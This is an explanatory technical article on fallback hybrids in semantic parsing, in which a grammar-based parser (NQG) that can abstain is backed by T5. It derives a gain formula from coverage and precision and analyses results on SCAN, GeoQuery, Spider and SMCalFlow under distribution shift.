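# Fallback hybrids: a precise system that can abstain, backed by a general neural model

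## How a fallback hybrid works and what its accuracy depends on

A fallback hybrid combines two systems that do the same task. The precise system is usually right when it answers, but on some inputs it returns nothing. The general model is a neural network that answers every input but may be wrong. The hybrid runs the precise system first and returns its output if there is one. Otherwise it returns the general model's output.

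Semantic parsing, the translation of everyday questions into a formal language that a database can run, offers a small example. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, describe a parser that works from a grammar. Each rule pairs a stretch of English with a stretch of the formal language, and may leave gaps for other rules to fill. Four rules are enough for the question "how many rivers pass through the largest state":

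- "how many A pass through B" becomes `answer(count(intersection(A, loc_1(B))))`
- "the largest A" becomes `largest(A)`
- "rivers" becomes `river`
- "state" becomes `state`

The parser combines the rules until they account for every word. The result is `answer(count(intersection(river, loc_1(largest(state)))))`, an instruction to count the rivers located in the largest state. The hybrid returns this translation without using the general model.

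"How many rivers run through the biggest state" means the same thing, but if the grammar holds only those four rules, none of them matches "run through" or "biggest". The parser cannot account for every word, so it returns no output. The hybrid then passes the question to T5, a general text-to-text neural model that Shaw and colleagues trained separately on the same task. T5 will produce a translation, which may be right, but the hybrid cannot check it.

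The arrangement predates this parser. *Production Ready Chatbots* (Tammewar, Pamecha and colleagues, 2017) describes a reminder-setting chatbot that first consulted a hand-built map of expected conversations and used a neural model when the map yielded no response. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues a closely related pattern, "Division by Competence", in which rules decide the cases they cover and pass on the rest. Its sample program is more cautious than a fallback hybrid because it gives the model's verdict to a human official as a non-binding note, whereas a fallback hybrid returns the general model's answer as its own.

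### Coverage, precision and recall

The precise system abstains when it returns no answer for an input. The inputs it answers are covered, and the rest are uncovered. Coverage, c, is the share of all inputs that are covered. Precision, p, is the share of the system's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of all inputs that the system answers correctly, which equals c times p.

Suppose a parser receives 1,000 questions, answers 800 of them and gets 768 right. Its coverage is 0.80, its precision 0.96 and its recall 0.768. If it worked alone and missing answers counted as mistakes, its accuracy would equal its recall, 76.8 percent. Shaw and colleagues score their parser this way when they test it alone. A precise system can therefore look mediocre in a table of results but still be useful in a hybrid, where another model answers the questions it skips.

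A system's precision means little unless its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, is also reported. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that may decline to predict, describes the two as competing goals, because a system can become more accurate on what it answers by answering only the safest inputs. For example, a parser that translates only one question in a hundred, but does so perfectly, has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.01.

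### The gain formula

Two more quantities complete the picture. Let a_cov be the general model's accuracy on the covered inputs and a_unc its accuracy on the uncovered ones. The hybrid uses the precise system's answers on a share c of the inputs, where it is right with frequency p. On the remaining share, 1 − c, it uses the general model's answers. Hence:

accuracy of the hybrid = c·p + (1 − c)·a_unc

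The general model working alone answers everything itself:

accuracy of the general model = c·a_cov + (1 − c)·a_unc

Subtracting the general model's accuracy from the hybrid's leaves the gain:

gain = c·(p − a_cov)

The general model's accuracy on uncovered inputs (a_unc) does not affect the hybrid's gain over the general model, because both return the same outputs on those inputs. Suppose a parser answers 80 percent of inputs (c = 0.80) and is right on 96 percent of those (p = 0.96), while the general model is right on 95 percent of the same inputs (a_cov = 0.95). If a_unc is 0.70, the hybrid scores 90.8 percent and the general model 90.0 percent. If a_unc is 0.40, they score 84.8 and 84.0 percent. Both scores are six percentage points lower, but the gain is still 0.8 points.

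Shaw and colleagues state that the hybrid beats T5 when the parser's precision is higher than T5's on the examples the parser covers. This is because the hybrid's accuracy differs from the general model's only on covered inputs where exactly one of the two systems is right. The gain is the number of covered inputs that only the precise system gets right, minus the number that only the general model gets right, divided by the total number of inputs. Even a flawless precise system therefore cannot gain more than c·(1 − a_cov), because it can only correct mistakes that the general model would have made on covered inputs.

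The formula holds exactly on any test set because it only counts right and wrong answers. It assumes nothing about how the two systems work or whether their errors are related. It does require that the general model used in the hybrid be the same one the hybrid is compared against. Tammewar and colleagues trained their neural model mainly for the conversations that the hand-built map could not handle, drawing 80 percent of its training responses from human agents and 20 percent from the map. A model specialised in this way may do better on uncovered inputs than a model meant to be deployed alone. That difference, multiplied by 1 − c, adds to the gain. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, which is reasonable for a parser on a benchmark but much less so for a program verifier.

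If a study reports coverage, precision and the two overall accuracies but not a_cov, readers can calculate a_cov as p − gain/c. At low coverage, this estimate is sensitive to rounding errors because the gain is divided by a small c. With c = 0.05, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the gain becomes an error of two points in a_cov.

### What happens when the test data shift

Standard supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this assumption does not hold exactly in deployment. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it formally as a difference between training and test in the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs. It separates covariate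 shift, where the inputs change but the right output for any given input stays the same, from semantic shift, where the relation between input and output changes too. For a question parser, covariate shift could mean longer questions, or familiar phrases in combinations that never occurred in training.

People who build fallback hybrids often expect the largest gain under distribution shift. Three settings with illustrative numbers show how that could happen and how much the gain depends on coverage.

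| Setting | c | p | a_cov | p − a_cov | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.8 points |
| Shifted data | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 12 points |
| Shifted data, collapsed coverage | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 1.2 points |

On familiar data, the parser answers four in five questions, but the general model already gets nearly all of those right, so the parser adds only 8 correct answers per 1,000 questions. Under distribution shift, the parser answers fewer questions and is slightly less precise, but it adds 120 correct answers per 1,000.

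The reasoning behind such numbers is that a rule either applies or does not. The rule for "the largest A" produces the same translation whether or not the phrase A appeared after "the largest" in the training data. If a shifted question consists of familiar pieces in a new order, the same rules can still assemble them into a correct answer. If it contains a piece that no rule matches, the parser abstains. The question then counts as uncovered, which lowers c but does not change p. The neural model must answer every question, and Hendrickx and colleagues note that many learned models struggle to extrapolate to regions absent from the training data. So p stays roughly the same while a_cov falls, and the gap between them widens.

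This argument assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their correct interpretations do not. Suppose users begin to mean "most populous" when they write "largest", while the grammar still translates the word as largest by area. The rules still apply, so coverage stays the same while precision drops, and nothing in the system's behaviour signals the change.

Even under covariate shift, the gain may not appear, because coverage may shrink. The strictness that keeps the parser precise also makes it return nothing when a question uses a new word. In the table, a tenfold drop in coverage cuts the gain from 12 points to 1.2, although both systems' accuracy on covered questions is unchanged. How far coverage can fall before shift stops helping depends on the gap between those two accuracies. With a gap of 24 points, the gain stays above the 0.8 points of the familiar setting until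 coverage drops below about 3.3 percent. With a gap of 5 points, it would already be below 0.8 points at 15 percent coverage.

It is also possible that the covered inputs are simply the easy ones. A shifted test set is rarely strange throughout, and the questions a grammar can still handle may be those that most resemble the training data. The general model may get these right as well and make nearly all its new mistakes elsewhere. Its overall accuracy then hides what matters. Consider two test sets on which the general model scores 70 percent, with c = 0.50 and p = 0.94 on both:

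- If the general model is right on 70 percent of covered and 70 percent of uncovered inputs, the hybrid scores 82 percent, a gain of 12 points.
- If the general model is right on 96 percent of covered and 44 percent of uncovered inputs, the hybrid scores 69 percent, a loss of one point.

Someone who compared the parser's 94 percent precision with the model's 70 percent overall accuracy would have predicted a large improvement in both cases. The two systems have to be compared on the same inputs, which is easy to overlook when judging a hybrid. A fall in the general model's overall accuracy does not by itself show that a precise system would help.

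### Two reasons for returning nothing

The parser in the opening example abstains because it cannot build a translation. Many other systems build an answer every time and withhold it when a confidence score is too low. Wu (2026) calls the first kind structural abstention and the second statistical abstention in *Never the Number*, which describes a system that answers business questions from a company database.

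Research on statistical abstention goes back at least to 1970, further than research on structural abstention. In its most common form, as Hendrickx and colleagues describe it, a model makes a prediction, a confidence function scores it, and the system rejects it if the score does not exceed a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are reliable, raises precision. Structural abstention has no threshold to adjust. Its coverage depends on which rules exist, so it grows only when someone writes more rules or a learning procedure finds them.

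The same division appears in work on cascades, which run models in sequence and use a deferral rule after each one to decide whether to stop or pass the input to the next. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) treats confidence as the simplest basis for deferral, though the best possible rule would weigh both models' chances of being right. A fallback hybrid is a two-model cascade that defers when the first system gives no output. Cascades mostly save computation by starting with a model that needs less of it, while a fallback hybrid usually starts with a precise system to gain accuracy.

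The reason for abstaining starts to matter under distribution shift. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that a model's probability estimates may be reasonable on training data but poor on a shifted test set. A threshold tuned on familiar inputs may then let through confident mistakes, lowering both p and a_cov. Abstaining only when the system produces no output avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a probability estimate. For similar reasons, Wu proposes a generative fallback that takes over when a question matches no template, without using a confidence score, and Handschuh and colleagues rule out the model's own confidence as a gate. Both are design arguments so far. Wu lists the fallback among directions not pursued, and Handschuh and colleagues have one demonstration run and no measurements of the pattern.

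Structural abstention also has weaknesses. The precise system abstains when no rule fits an input, so it doesn't catch a faulty rule that does fit. Wu acknowledges that a badly written template is a silent bug that produces wrong answers without warning. The system will also answer an ambiguous question that matches a rule unless the designers have added a check, as Wu's team did for requests that would count the same shop twice under overlapping categories. The decision to abstain doesn't depend on how well the general model would do, so the precise system keeps every input it can answer, including any that the general model would have answered better.

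Some systems use both triggers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) counts a prediction as an abstention if the output is unreadable, the model returns no choice, or the confidence value is missing or below the threshold. The cause of an abstention doesn't affect the gain formula, since every abstention sends one more input to the general model, but it matters a good deal for predicting how c and p will behave on new data. A single abstention rate that mixes unreadable outputs with low scores is therefore of little use for that prediction.

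## NQG-T5: a grammar-based parser that can fail to answer

The river example comes from NQG-T5, a fallback hybrid that Shaw and colleagues built at Google Research. NQG is the precise system and T5 is the general model. NQG is named for its two parts, a neural parsing model and a quasi-synchronous grammar. Whether NQG answers depends almost entirely on the grammar, which an algorithm extracts from training examples.

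### Questions, queries and new combinations

GeoQuery, a common test for semantic parsers, is a set of 880 questions about US geography. Shaw and colleagues use a version that pairs each question with a query in FunQL, the language of nested functions from the river example. The nesting tends to follow the structure of the English. People wrote the questions, so the same request can appear in several wordings.

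Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. In *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization*, Herzig and Berant (2020) give the example of a model that is trained on "What states border China?" and "What is the largest state?" but fails on "What states border the largest state?", even though every word in that question appears in the first two.

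*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a dataset for studying this ability in isolation. SCAN pairs simple commands such as "walk twice" with sequences of actions. A small grammar generates all 20,910 commands from 13 words, and each command has one correct translation. In one experiment, the training set contained "jump" only as a command by itself, but it contained the full range of commands for other verbs, such as "walk", "run twice" and "look left". The test commands combined "jump" with other words, as in "jump twice". Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent neural networks, and the best got 1.2 percent of the test commands right.

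When they repeated the experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command, the best network reached 90.3 percent. They attributed this to the networks having seen the left-turn action in the translations of many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the jump action appeared only in the translation of "jump" itself. Adding 32 different combined "jump" commands to the training set raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 88.4 percent. The networks needed many examples to learn a pattern that a single rule can express: "x twice" means doing x two times, whatever x means. T5, which had far more prior training, later got nearly all the "jump" commands right but did badly on some of SCAN's other tests.

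### Rules that write two strings at once

An ordinary context-free grammar builds a string by replacing placeholder symbols with words, more placeholders, or both. A synchronous grammar builds two strings in parallel. Each rule has a source side and a target side, and matching numbers link the placeholders on the two sides. *Synchronous Context-Free Grammars and Optimal Linear Parsing Strategies* (2013) describes each step of a derivation as rewriting a pair of strings into a new pair.

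NQG's grammar has a single placeholder symbol, NT, short for "non-terminal". Four rules are enough for the command "jump twice and walk", an example from Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, which describes a successor to NQG:

- "NT1 and NT2" pairs with `NT1 NT2`
- "NT1 twice" pairs with `NT1 NT1`
- "jump" pairs with `JUMP`
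- "walk" pairs with `WALK`

The derivation starts from a bare placeholder on each side and applies one rule at a time:

| Rule applied | Source string | Target string |
|---|---|---|
| and | NT1 and NT2 | `NT1 NT2` |
| twice | NT1 twice and NT2 | `NT1 NT1 NT2` |
| jump | jump twice and NT2 | `JUMP JUMP NT2` |
| walk | jump twice and walk | `JUMP JUMP WALK` |

The rule for "twice" makes the grammar quasi-synchronous, because it uses one source placeholder twice on the target side, while a strictly synchronous grammar links placeholders one to one. *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Latent Neural Grammars* (Kim, 2021) uses a looser quasi-synchronous grammar for translation between English and French, because a sentence and its translation often differ in structure and a synchronous grammar requires their trees to have the same shape.

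When the parser is used, it has only the source string and must find the rules that account for it. It parses short stretches of text first and then longer ones, using a method similar to the CKY parsing algorithm. "Jump" and "walk" each match a rule. "Jump twice" then matches the rule for "twice", with "jump" in the placeholder, and the whole command matches the rule for "and". To keep this search fast, Shaw and colleagues allow at most two placeholders on a rule's source side.

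If the command contains "hop", a word outside SCAN's vocabulary, instead of "jump", the parser can still match "walk". But no rule has "hop" on its source side, so nothing can fill the gap before "twice". Without a translation for "hop twice", the rule for "and" lacks its left half, and no derivation covers all four words. Although the other three words are familiar and the command's structure has not changed, the parser returns nothing, not even `WALK` as a partial answer, and the command goes to T5.

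### Learning the grammar by compression

The induction algorithm starts with one rule for each training example, with the whole question on the source side and the whole query on the target side. For datasets where questions and queries share words, it also adds identity rules, such as one that pairs "state" with `state`. This first grammar reproduces the training data perfectly, but it is very large and can parse few new questions.

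Shaw and colleagues then look for a smaller grammar, following the principle of minimum description length. The best grammar, on this principle, is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the grammar itself and the extra information needed to pick out the correct queries with its help. The quantity to minimise is:

L = l_N·C_N + l_T·C_T − Σ log₂(D_right / D_all)

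C_N is the number of placeholders in all the rules, and C_T is the number of words and query symbols. The constants l_N and l_T are the number of bits used to encode each placeholder and each word or query symbol, respectively. l_N is always 1, while l_T is 8 for GeoQuery and 32 for SCAN, so the algorithm strongly favors replacing repeated text with placeholders.

The last term is a sum over the training examples. D_all is the number of all derivations the grammar allows for a question, and D_right is the number that lead to the correct query. If all of them are correct, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the example adds nothing. Under the four SCAN rules above, "walk and jump twice" has two derivations. The correct one gives `WALK JUMP JUMP`, but the other applies "twice" to "walk and jump" and gives `WALK JUMP WALK JUMP`. Half of the derivations are correct, so this example adds 1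 bit. Without this penalty, the algorithm could shorten the grammar with rules so general that they also produced many wrong translations.

Shaw and colleagues illustrate one step of the algorithm with a rule that pairs "largest state" with `largest(state)`. With the GeoQuery settings, this rule takes 48 bits, for two words and four query symbols, counting each bracket. The algorithm can split it into a rule that pairs "largest NT1" with `largest(NT1)` and another that pairs "state" with `state`. The first takes 34 bits, and the second is already in the grammar as an identity rule. If the new rule creates no wrong derivations, the split saves 14 bits. If the grammar also has a rule for "largest city" and an identity rule for "city", the new rule makes the "largest city" rule redundant too, which saves another 48 bits.

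In each round, the algorithm considers splits in which the existing grammar can already derive one of the two halves. It adds the rule that reduces L the most and deletes every rule that this makes unnecessary, as long as the grammar can still derive all the training examples. It stops when no addition would reduce L. Because the search is greedy, it can miss a better grammar that can only be reached through a step that raises L. For large datasets, the algorithm runs only on the shortest examples (500 of them for SCAN), then adds a rule for each longer example that the grammar can't yet derive.

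The sizes of the resulting grammars show how much reusable structure the algorithm found. Spider, the third dataset, pairs English questions with queries in SQL, the standard database language.

| Dataset | Training examples | Rules | Examples per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 16,727 | 21 | 796.5 |
| GeoQuery | 600 | 234 | 2.6 |
| Spider | 3,282 | 4,155 | 0.79 |

SCAN compresses so well because a small grammar generated it. GeoQuery's 234 rules mix general patterns with wordings specific to a few questions. Spider's grammar is larger than its training set because the identity rules remain and the algorithm found little else to merge. Coverage falls in the same order. NQG answers every SCAN test command, about 80 percent of GeoQuery's standard test questions and at most 1.5 percent of Spider's.

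### Choosing a derivation and checking the result

A grammar with one kind of placeholder is permissive, since any phrase can fill any gap. Qiu and colleagues note that an unambiguous grammar for SCAN needs at least two kinds. NQG accepts the ambiguity and uses a neural model to choose among the derivations. BERT, a pretrained language encoder, converts each piece of the question into a vector that reflects its context. Whenever a derivation applies a rule to a stretch of text, the model computes a score from that rule and the vectors at the two ends of the stretch. The score of a derivation, s(z), is the sum of these rule scores, and its probability is:

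p(z) = exp(s(z)) / Σ exp(s(z′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every derivation z′ that the grammar allows for the question. The training data contain correct queries but not correct derivations, so training raises the combined probability of all the derivations that lead to the right query. When answering a question, the parser picks the derivation with the highest score.

These probabilities don't help NQG decide whether to abstain. They are relative to the other available derivations, so if the grammar allows only one, its probability is 1 however poorly it fits the question. Whether NQG abstains therefore depends on its grammar, not its neural network. The scorer also doesn't need to be large. Qiu and colleagues found that, on the same GeoQuery grammar, a simple probability model with 51,200 parameters was about as accurate as a BERT scorer with more than 110 million.

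NQG can also abstain after it has found a derivation. A second grammar defines which outputs are valid queries for the task, and if it can't generate the output of the top-scoring derivation, NQG returns nothing. For GeoQuery, Qiu and colleagues base this grammar on FunQL's operators and the types of object in the database. Such checks exist because combining parts freely can produce nonsense, such as Herzig and Berant's example `capital(placeid('mount mckinley'))`, a query for the capital of a mountain. Their own parser keeps several candidates and returns the best one that passes its type check. NQG tests only the top-scoring derivation, so it will sometimes abstain even though the second would have given a valid query. Neither check can catch a valid query that doesn't match the user's question.

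### T5 as the fallback

T5 is a Transformer network pretrained on large amounts of text. Shaw and colleagues fine-tuned versions with 220 million and 3 billion parameters for each parsing task. T5 reads the question and writes the query one token at a time, basing each token on the question and the tokens already written. It doesn't need a matching stored rule, so given "hop twice and walk", it will write some sequence of actions and may even treat "hop" as similar to "jump". Because no rules constrain its output, it can also write an invalid query or add a condition that isn't in the question.

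Shaw and colleagues train the two parts separately. T5 therefore trains on the whole training set, including the examples that the grammar handles well, without information about where NQG abstains. Unlike the reminder chatbot's specialised model, the T5 in the hybrid is the same model as the T5 tested alone, so the gain formula holds exactly.

### Why NQG is precise but often returns nothing

NQG is precise because it answers only under strict conditions. Its rules must together reproduce the training data, a derivation must account for every word of the question, and the output must be a valid query. On GeoQuery's standard test, about 96 percent of the answers it gives are correct. But each condition can also make NQG abstain on a question it might have answered correctly.

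The requirement to match every word exactly is probably the easiest to fail, as "run through" did in the river example. The grammar can include synonyms, and has a rule that pairs "towns" with `cities`, but it has no general way to represent that two phrases mean similar things. Each wording needs its own rule, and the algorithm can only find rules for wordings in the training data. BERT's vectors may well reflect the similarity between "run through" and "pass through", but the scorer only ranks derivations that the grammar has already found.

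NQG needs a rule even for words that add nothing to the query. One such rule turns "names of NT1" into `NT1`. Herzig and Berant's parser can instead mark words like "What is the" as having no effect on the meaning. Giving NQG this ability would increase its coverage but probably reduce its precision, because it could also skip an unfamiliar word that matters, such as "excluding".

Kim replaces the fixed list of rules with a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible rule. Qiu and colleagues write that this can avoid the coverage problems of grammars tied to particular words, though it can be slow on long inputs. This approach would suit a fallback hybrid less well, because if the parser can find some derivation for almost any input, the system can no longer rely on failed parses to decide when to use the general model.

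The grammar has a similar limitation with queries. `intersection(a, b)` and `intersection(b, a)` return the same results, but the grammar treats them as unrelated strings. If two training queries list the same conditions in different orders, the algorithm can't match them to one pattern, and it may keep two narrow rules instead of one general rule that would cover more new questions.

SQL is harder for NQG than FunQL because its queries don't follow the structure of English phrases. In FunQL, "states that the Ohio runs through" becomes one nested expression. In SQL, the same phrase might add a table to one clause and a condition to another, with unrelated text in between. An NQG rule can copy a phrase's translation into several places, but it can't split the translation between them. Most of the rules that the algorithm finds for Spider therefore just leave gaps for names and values. For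 example, one rule turns "what is the id of the NT1 named NT2 ?" into `select rid from NT1 where name = "NT2"`. Shaw and colleagues suggest that translating into an intermediate language closer to English, such as SemQL, might help.

Other gaps in coverage come more from NQG's design than from the languages involved. Qiu and colleagues found that NQG's grammar could derive only 64.9 percent of the test examples in COGS, a synthetic dataset that pairs sentences with formal representations of their meaning. Their successor system reached 99.9 percent with a revised induction algorithm and up to four placeholders per rule instead of two. The extra placeholders suit verbs like "give", which need a giver, a gift and a recipient.

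Larger rules do not help with unfamiliar names. In SMCalFlow, a dataset of calendar requests, the parser has to copy strings such as "sales meeting" and "Sam" from the request into the program. The grammars of Qiu and colleagues cannot copy a name that never appeared in training, which is one reason for their low coverage there. The names of states and rivers in GeoQuery would pose the same problem, but Shaw and colleagues replace them with markers such as `m0` before either model receives the question. Part of NQG's coverage on GeoQuery therefore depends on this replacement, and a deployed system would need a reliable way to recognise names to achieve the same coverage.

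## NQG-T5 on familiar and shifted test data

Shaw and colleagues tested NQG-T5 on three datasets, SCAN, GeoQuery and Spider, each divided into training and test examples in four ways. Some of these twelve splits put similar examples on both sides, while others make the test examples differ from the training examples in a specific way. Depending on the split, the hybrid scored from 0.2 percentage points lower than T5 alone to 85.6 points higher.

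### How the splits differ

GeoQuery's standard split has 600 training questions and 280 test questions of the same general kind. For the other three splits, Shaw and colleagues divided the 880 questions roughly in half. In the template split, no query pattern appears in both the training set and the test set. The length split puts the shorter queries in the training set and the longer ones in the test set.

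The last split, target maximum compound divergence (TMCD), fills the test set with new combinations of known query parts. The parts, or atoms, are single FunQL symbols such as `longest` and `river`. A compound joins a symbol to one directly inside it, as in `longest(river)`. The algorithm starts from a random split and swaps examples until every atom occurs at least once in the training set. It then keeps swapping pairs of examples for as long as this increases the compound divergence:

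D = 1 − Σ f_k^0.1 · g_k^0.9

Here f_k is compound k's share of all compounds in the training set, and g_k is its share in the test set. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no compound in common. Because the exponent on f_k is small, a test compound that is rare in training raises D much less than one that is absent. A compound with a 10 percent share of the test set adds 0.1 to the sum if it has the same share of the training set, 0.063 if its training share is only 0.1 percent, and nothing if it never occurs in training.

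By this measure, GeoQuery's length split (0.17) is almost as far from its training data as the TMCD split (0.19). The template split scores 0.07 and the standard split 0.03.

Two of the SCAN splits hold back combinations with "jump" or "turn left" from training, as in Lake and Baroni's experiments, and a third tests longer commands. The fourth uses maximum compound divergence (MCD), which TMCD adapts to questions written by people. On Spider, Shaw and colleagues made random, template, length and TMCD splits, each with about 3,280 training and 1,095 test questions. The training and test questions are about the same databases, so unfamiliar tables are not the main difficulty.

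The table gives percentages, except for the gain, which is in percentage points. "NQG alone" counts every abstention as a mistake.

| Split | Coverage | Precision | NQG alone | T5-Base | Hybrid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN jump | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| SCAN turn left | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62.0 | 100 | 38.0 |
| SCAN length | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14.4 | 100 | 85.6 |
| SCAN MCD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15.4 | 100 | 84.6 |
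| GeoQuery standard | 80.2 | 95.7 | 76.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| GeoQuery template | 64.5 | 95.8 | 61.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 1.8 |
| GeoQuery length | 43.3 | 86.4 | 37.4 | 39.1 | 52.2 | 13.1 |
| GeoQuery TMCD | 43.7 | 94.1 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 56.6 | 2.3 |
| Spider random | 1.5 | 87.5 | 1.3 | 82.0 | 81.8 | −0.2 |
| Spider template | 0.5 | 83.3 | 0.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | −0.1 |
| Spider length | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
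| Spider TMCD | 0.6 | 85.7 | 0.5 | 60.9 | 60.8 | −0.1 |

### SCAN and Spider

On SCAN, NQG answers every command correctly, so the hybrid never uses T5 and its gain over T5 equals T5's error rate. These results confirm that the induction algorithm recovered SCAN's rules, but they don't test the fallback. Success on SCAN also poorly predicts success on questions written by people. CGPS, a neural network designed for compositional generalization, scored 20.3 percent on SCAN's length split, ahead of T5-Base. On GeoQuery's length split, it scored 9.3 percent, against 39.1 percent for T5-Base.

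Spider is the opposite case, because NQG almost never answers. On the random split it answered 16 of the 1,094 test questions and got 14 right. The hybrid did slightly worse than T5-Base alone, even though NQG's precision of 87.5 percent was higher than T5-Base's overall accuracy of 82.0 percent. The loss of 0.2 points corresponds to two questions, so T5 must have answered all 16 correctly. The same calculation works for the template and TMCD splits, where NQG answered six and seven questions and made one mistake on each. Across the three splits, NQG got 25 of its 29 answers right, while T5 got all 29. The questions simple enough for the grammar were evidently simple enough for T5 too, and the loss was small only because NQG answered so few.

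### Why the gain on GeoQuery depends on the kind of shift

GeoQuery is the informative case because both components answer a substantial share of the questions. Shaw and colleagues don't report T5's accuracy separately for covered and uncovered questions, but the gain formula gives an estimate for each. The estimates below are approximate because they use the paper's rounded figures, and the figures for NQG and the hybrid are averages over three runs.

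| GeoQuery split | T5-Base on covered questions | NQG's lead on covered questions | T5-Base on uncovered questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 96% | 0 points | about 81% | 0.0 |
| Template | about 93% | 3 points | about 76% | 1.8 |
| Length | about 56% | 30 points | about 26% | 13.1 |
| TMCD | about 89% | 5 points | about 28% | 2.3 |

On the length split, T5 is wrong on many of the questions that NQG answers, so NQG has many mistakes to correct. On the TMCD split, NQG has almost the same coverage and higher precision, but T5 is already right on about 89 percent of the questions that NQG answers. Most of T5's mistakes there are on questions where NQG abstains, so the hybrid makes them too.

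On the TMCD split, comparing NQG's precision (94.1 percent) with T5's accuracy on the whole test set (54.3 percent) would suggest a gain of about 17 points, but the actual gain was 2.3. The amount of shift doesn't reliably predict the gain either, since the length and TMCD splits have similar compound divergence but very different gains. The claim that fallback helps most under distribution shift therefore holds clearly for longer queries but only weakly for new combinations.

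T5's mistakes on the two splits seem to have different causes. Shaw and colleagues found that T5's outputs on the length split were not much longer than the longest training query. T5 can therefore fail on a long question even when every part of it is familiar. The grammar has no such limit, because it can apply its rules as many times as a question requires.

On the TMCD split, 53 percent of T5-Base's mistakes involve an atom that occurs in only one training example. Such atoms are probably hard for the grammar too. With a single example, the induction algorithm may keep a narrow rule that matches few new questions, so NQG abstains on many of the questions T5 gets wrong.

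Other mistakes come from T5's tendency to produce sequences like those it saw in training. For "how many states are next to major rivers", the correct query contains `intersection(major, river)`. T5 wrote `intersection(major, intersection(river, m0))`, adding a placeholder for a name that the question doesn't contain. In the training queries, `major` was followed by `intersection` 28 times and never by `river`. About a quarter of T5-Base's mistakes on this split begin where the correct next symbol had never followed the previous two symbols in training. A grammar can correct such mistakes on the questions it covers.

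NQG's precision also fell under shift, to 86.4 percent on the length split, perhaps because longer questions allow more derivations and so more chances to choose a wrong one. The gain was large because T5's accuracy on the same questions fell much further.

### How well these results hold up

The hybrid's 1.8-point gain on the template split is not reliable. Its accuracy there had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across the three runs, which all used the same trained T5 model. Qiu and colleagues also made three new template splits, on which NQG-T5 averaged 84.2 percent and T5 alone averaged 84.8. The hybrid gained 2.2 points on three new TMCD splits, similar to its earlier gain, and about 12 points on a subset of the original length test.

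Qiu and colleagues also measured T5-Base's accuracy on covered questions directly, using the grammar of their successor system, CSL (Compositional Structure Learner). T5-Base got 97.2 percent right on the standard split, 93.1 percent on template, 51.2 percent on length and 88.4 percent on TMCD. The estimates for NQG were 96, 93, 56 and 89 percent. The pattern is the same, though this is only a rough check because the grammar and some of the splits were different.

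Results on the new TMCD splits also fit the explanation about rare atoms. When Qiu and colleagues required every atom in the test set to occur at least twice in training, T5-Base's overall accuracy rose from 54.3 to 69.2 percent. Compared with the earlier estimates, its accuracy was about the same on covered questions and roughly twice as high on uncovered ones, at 53.8 percent.

On SMCalFlow, a dataset of calendar requests, the hybrid of CSL's grammar and T5 did worse than T5 alone on familiar test data but better on shifted data. In the familiar test, requests involve either calendar events or a company's staff directory, and the training data contain thousands of similar examples. The grammar covered 30.5 percent of these requests and was right on 85.6 percent of those it covered, while T5 was right on 96.0 percent of the same requests. As a result, the hybrid scored 81.6 percent overall,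 against 84.7 for T5 alone. The shifted test used requests that combine the two domains, such as "create an event with my manager", after only eight such examples in training. Coverage fell to 6.6 percent, but on the covered requests the grammar was right 79.6 percent of the time and T5 only 52.3 percent. The hybrid beat T5 alone by 1.8 points, a gain limited by the low coverage.

### Training on the grammar's examples instead

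A fallback hybrid can't improve the neural model's answers on uncovered inputs. Qiu and colleagues therefore used the grammar to produce training data, an approach called data augmentation. Unlike NQG, CSL can generate new questions with their queries, combining rules according to probabilities learned from the training data. Qiu and colleagues sampled 100,000 question-query pairs, mixed them with the original examples in about equal proportion and fine-tuned T5-Base on the result. The fine-tuned model answers every question without the grammar.

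The table compares the grammar, ordinary T5-Base and augmented T5-Base. All figures are percentages.

| Split | Coverage | Grammar, covered | T5, covered | Augmented T5, covered | T5, uncovered | Augmented T5, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery standard | 76.3 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 78.9 | 77.9 |
| GeoQuery template | 61.0 | 96.6 | 93.1 | 97.1 | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| GeoQuery length | 29.0 | 91.6 | 51.2 | 83.6 | 35.4 | 61.3 |
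| GeoQuery TMCD | 44.3 | 90.3 | 88.4 | 93.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| SMCalFlow, one domain | 30.5 | 85.6 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| SMCalFlow, combined domains | 6.6 | 79.6 | 52.3 | 72.7 | 33.4 | 50.1 |

The difference is clearest on the length split. T5 alone scored 40.0 percent, T5 with CSL as the precise system scored 51.7, and augmented T5 scored 67.8. Much of the extra improvement came from questions that the grammar can't parse, where accuracy rose from 35.4 to 61.3 percent. The sampled examples can include queries longer than any in the original training set. T5 may have learned from them to write longer outputs, including for wordings that no rule matches.

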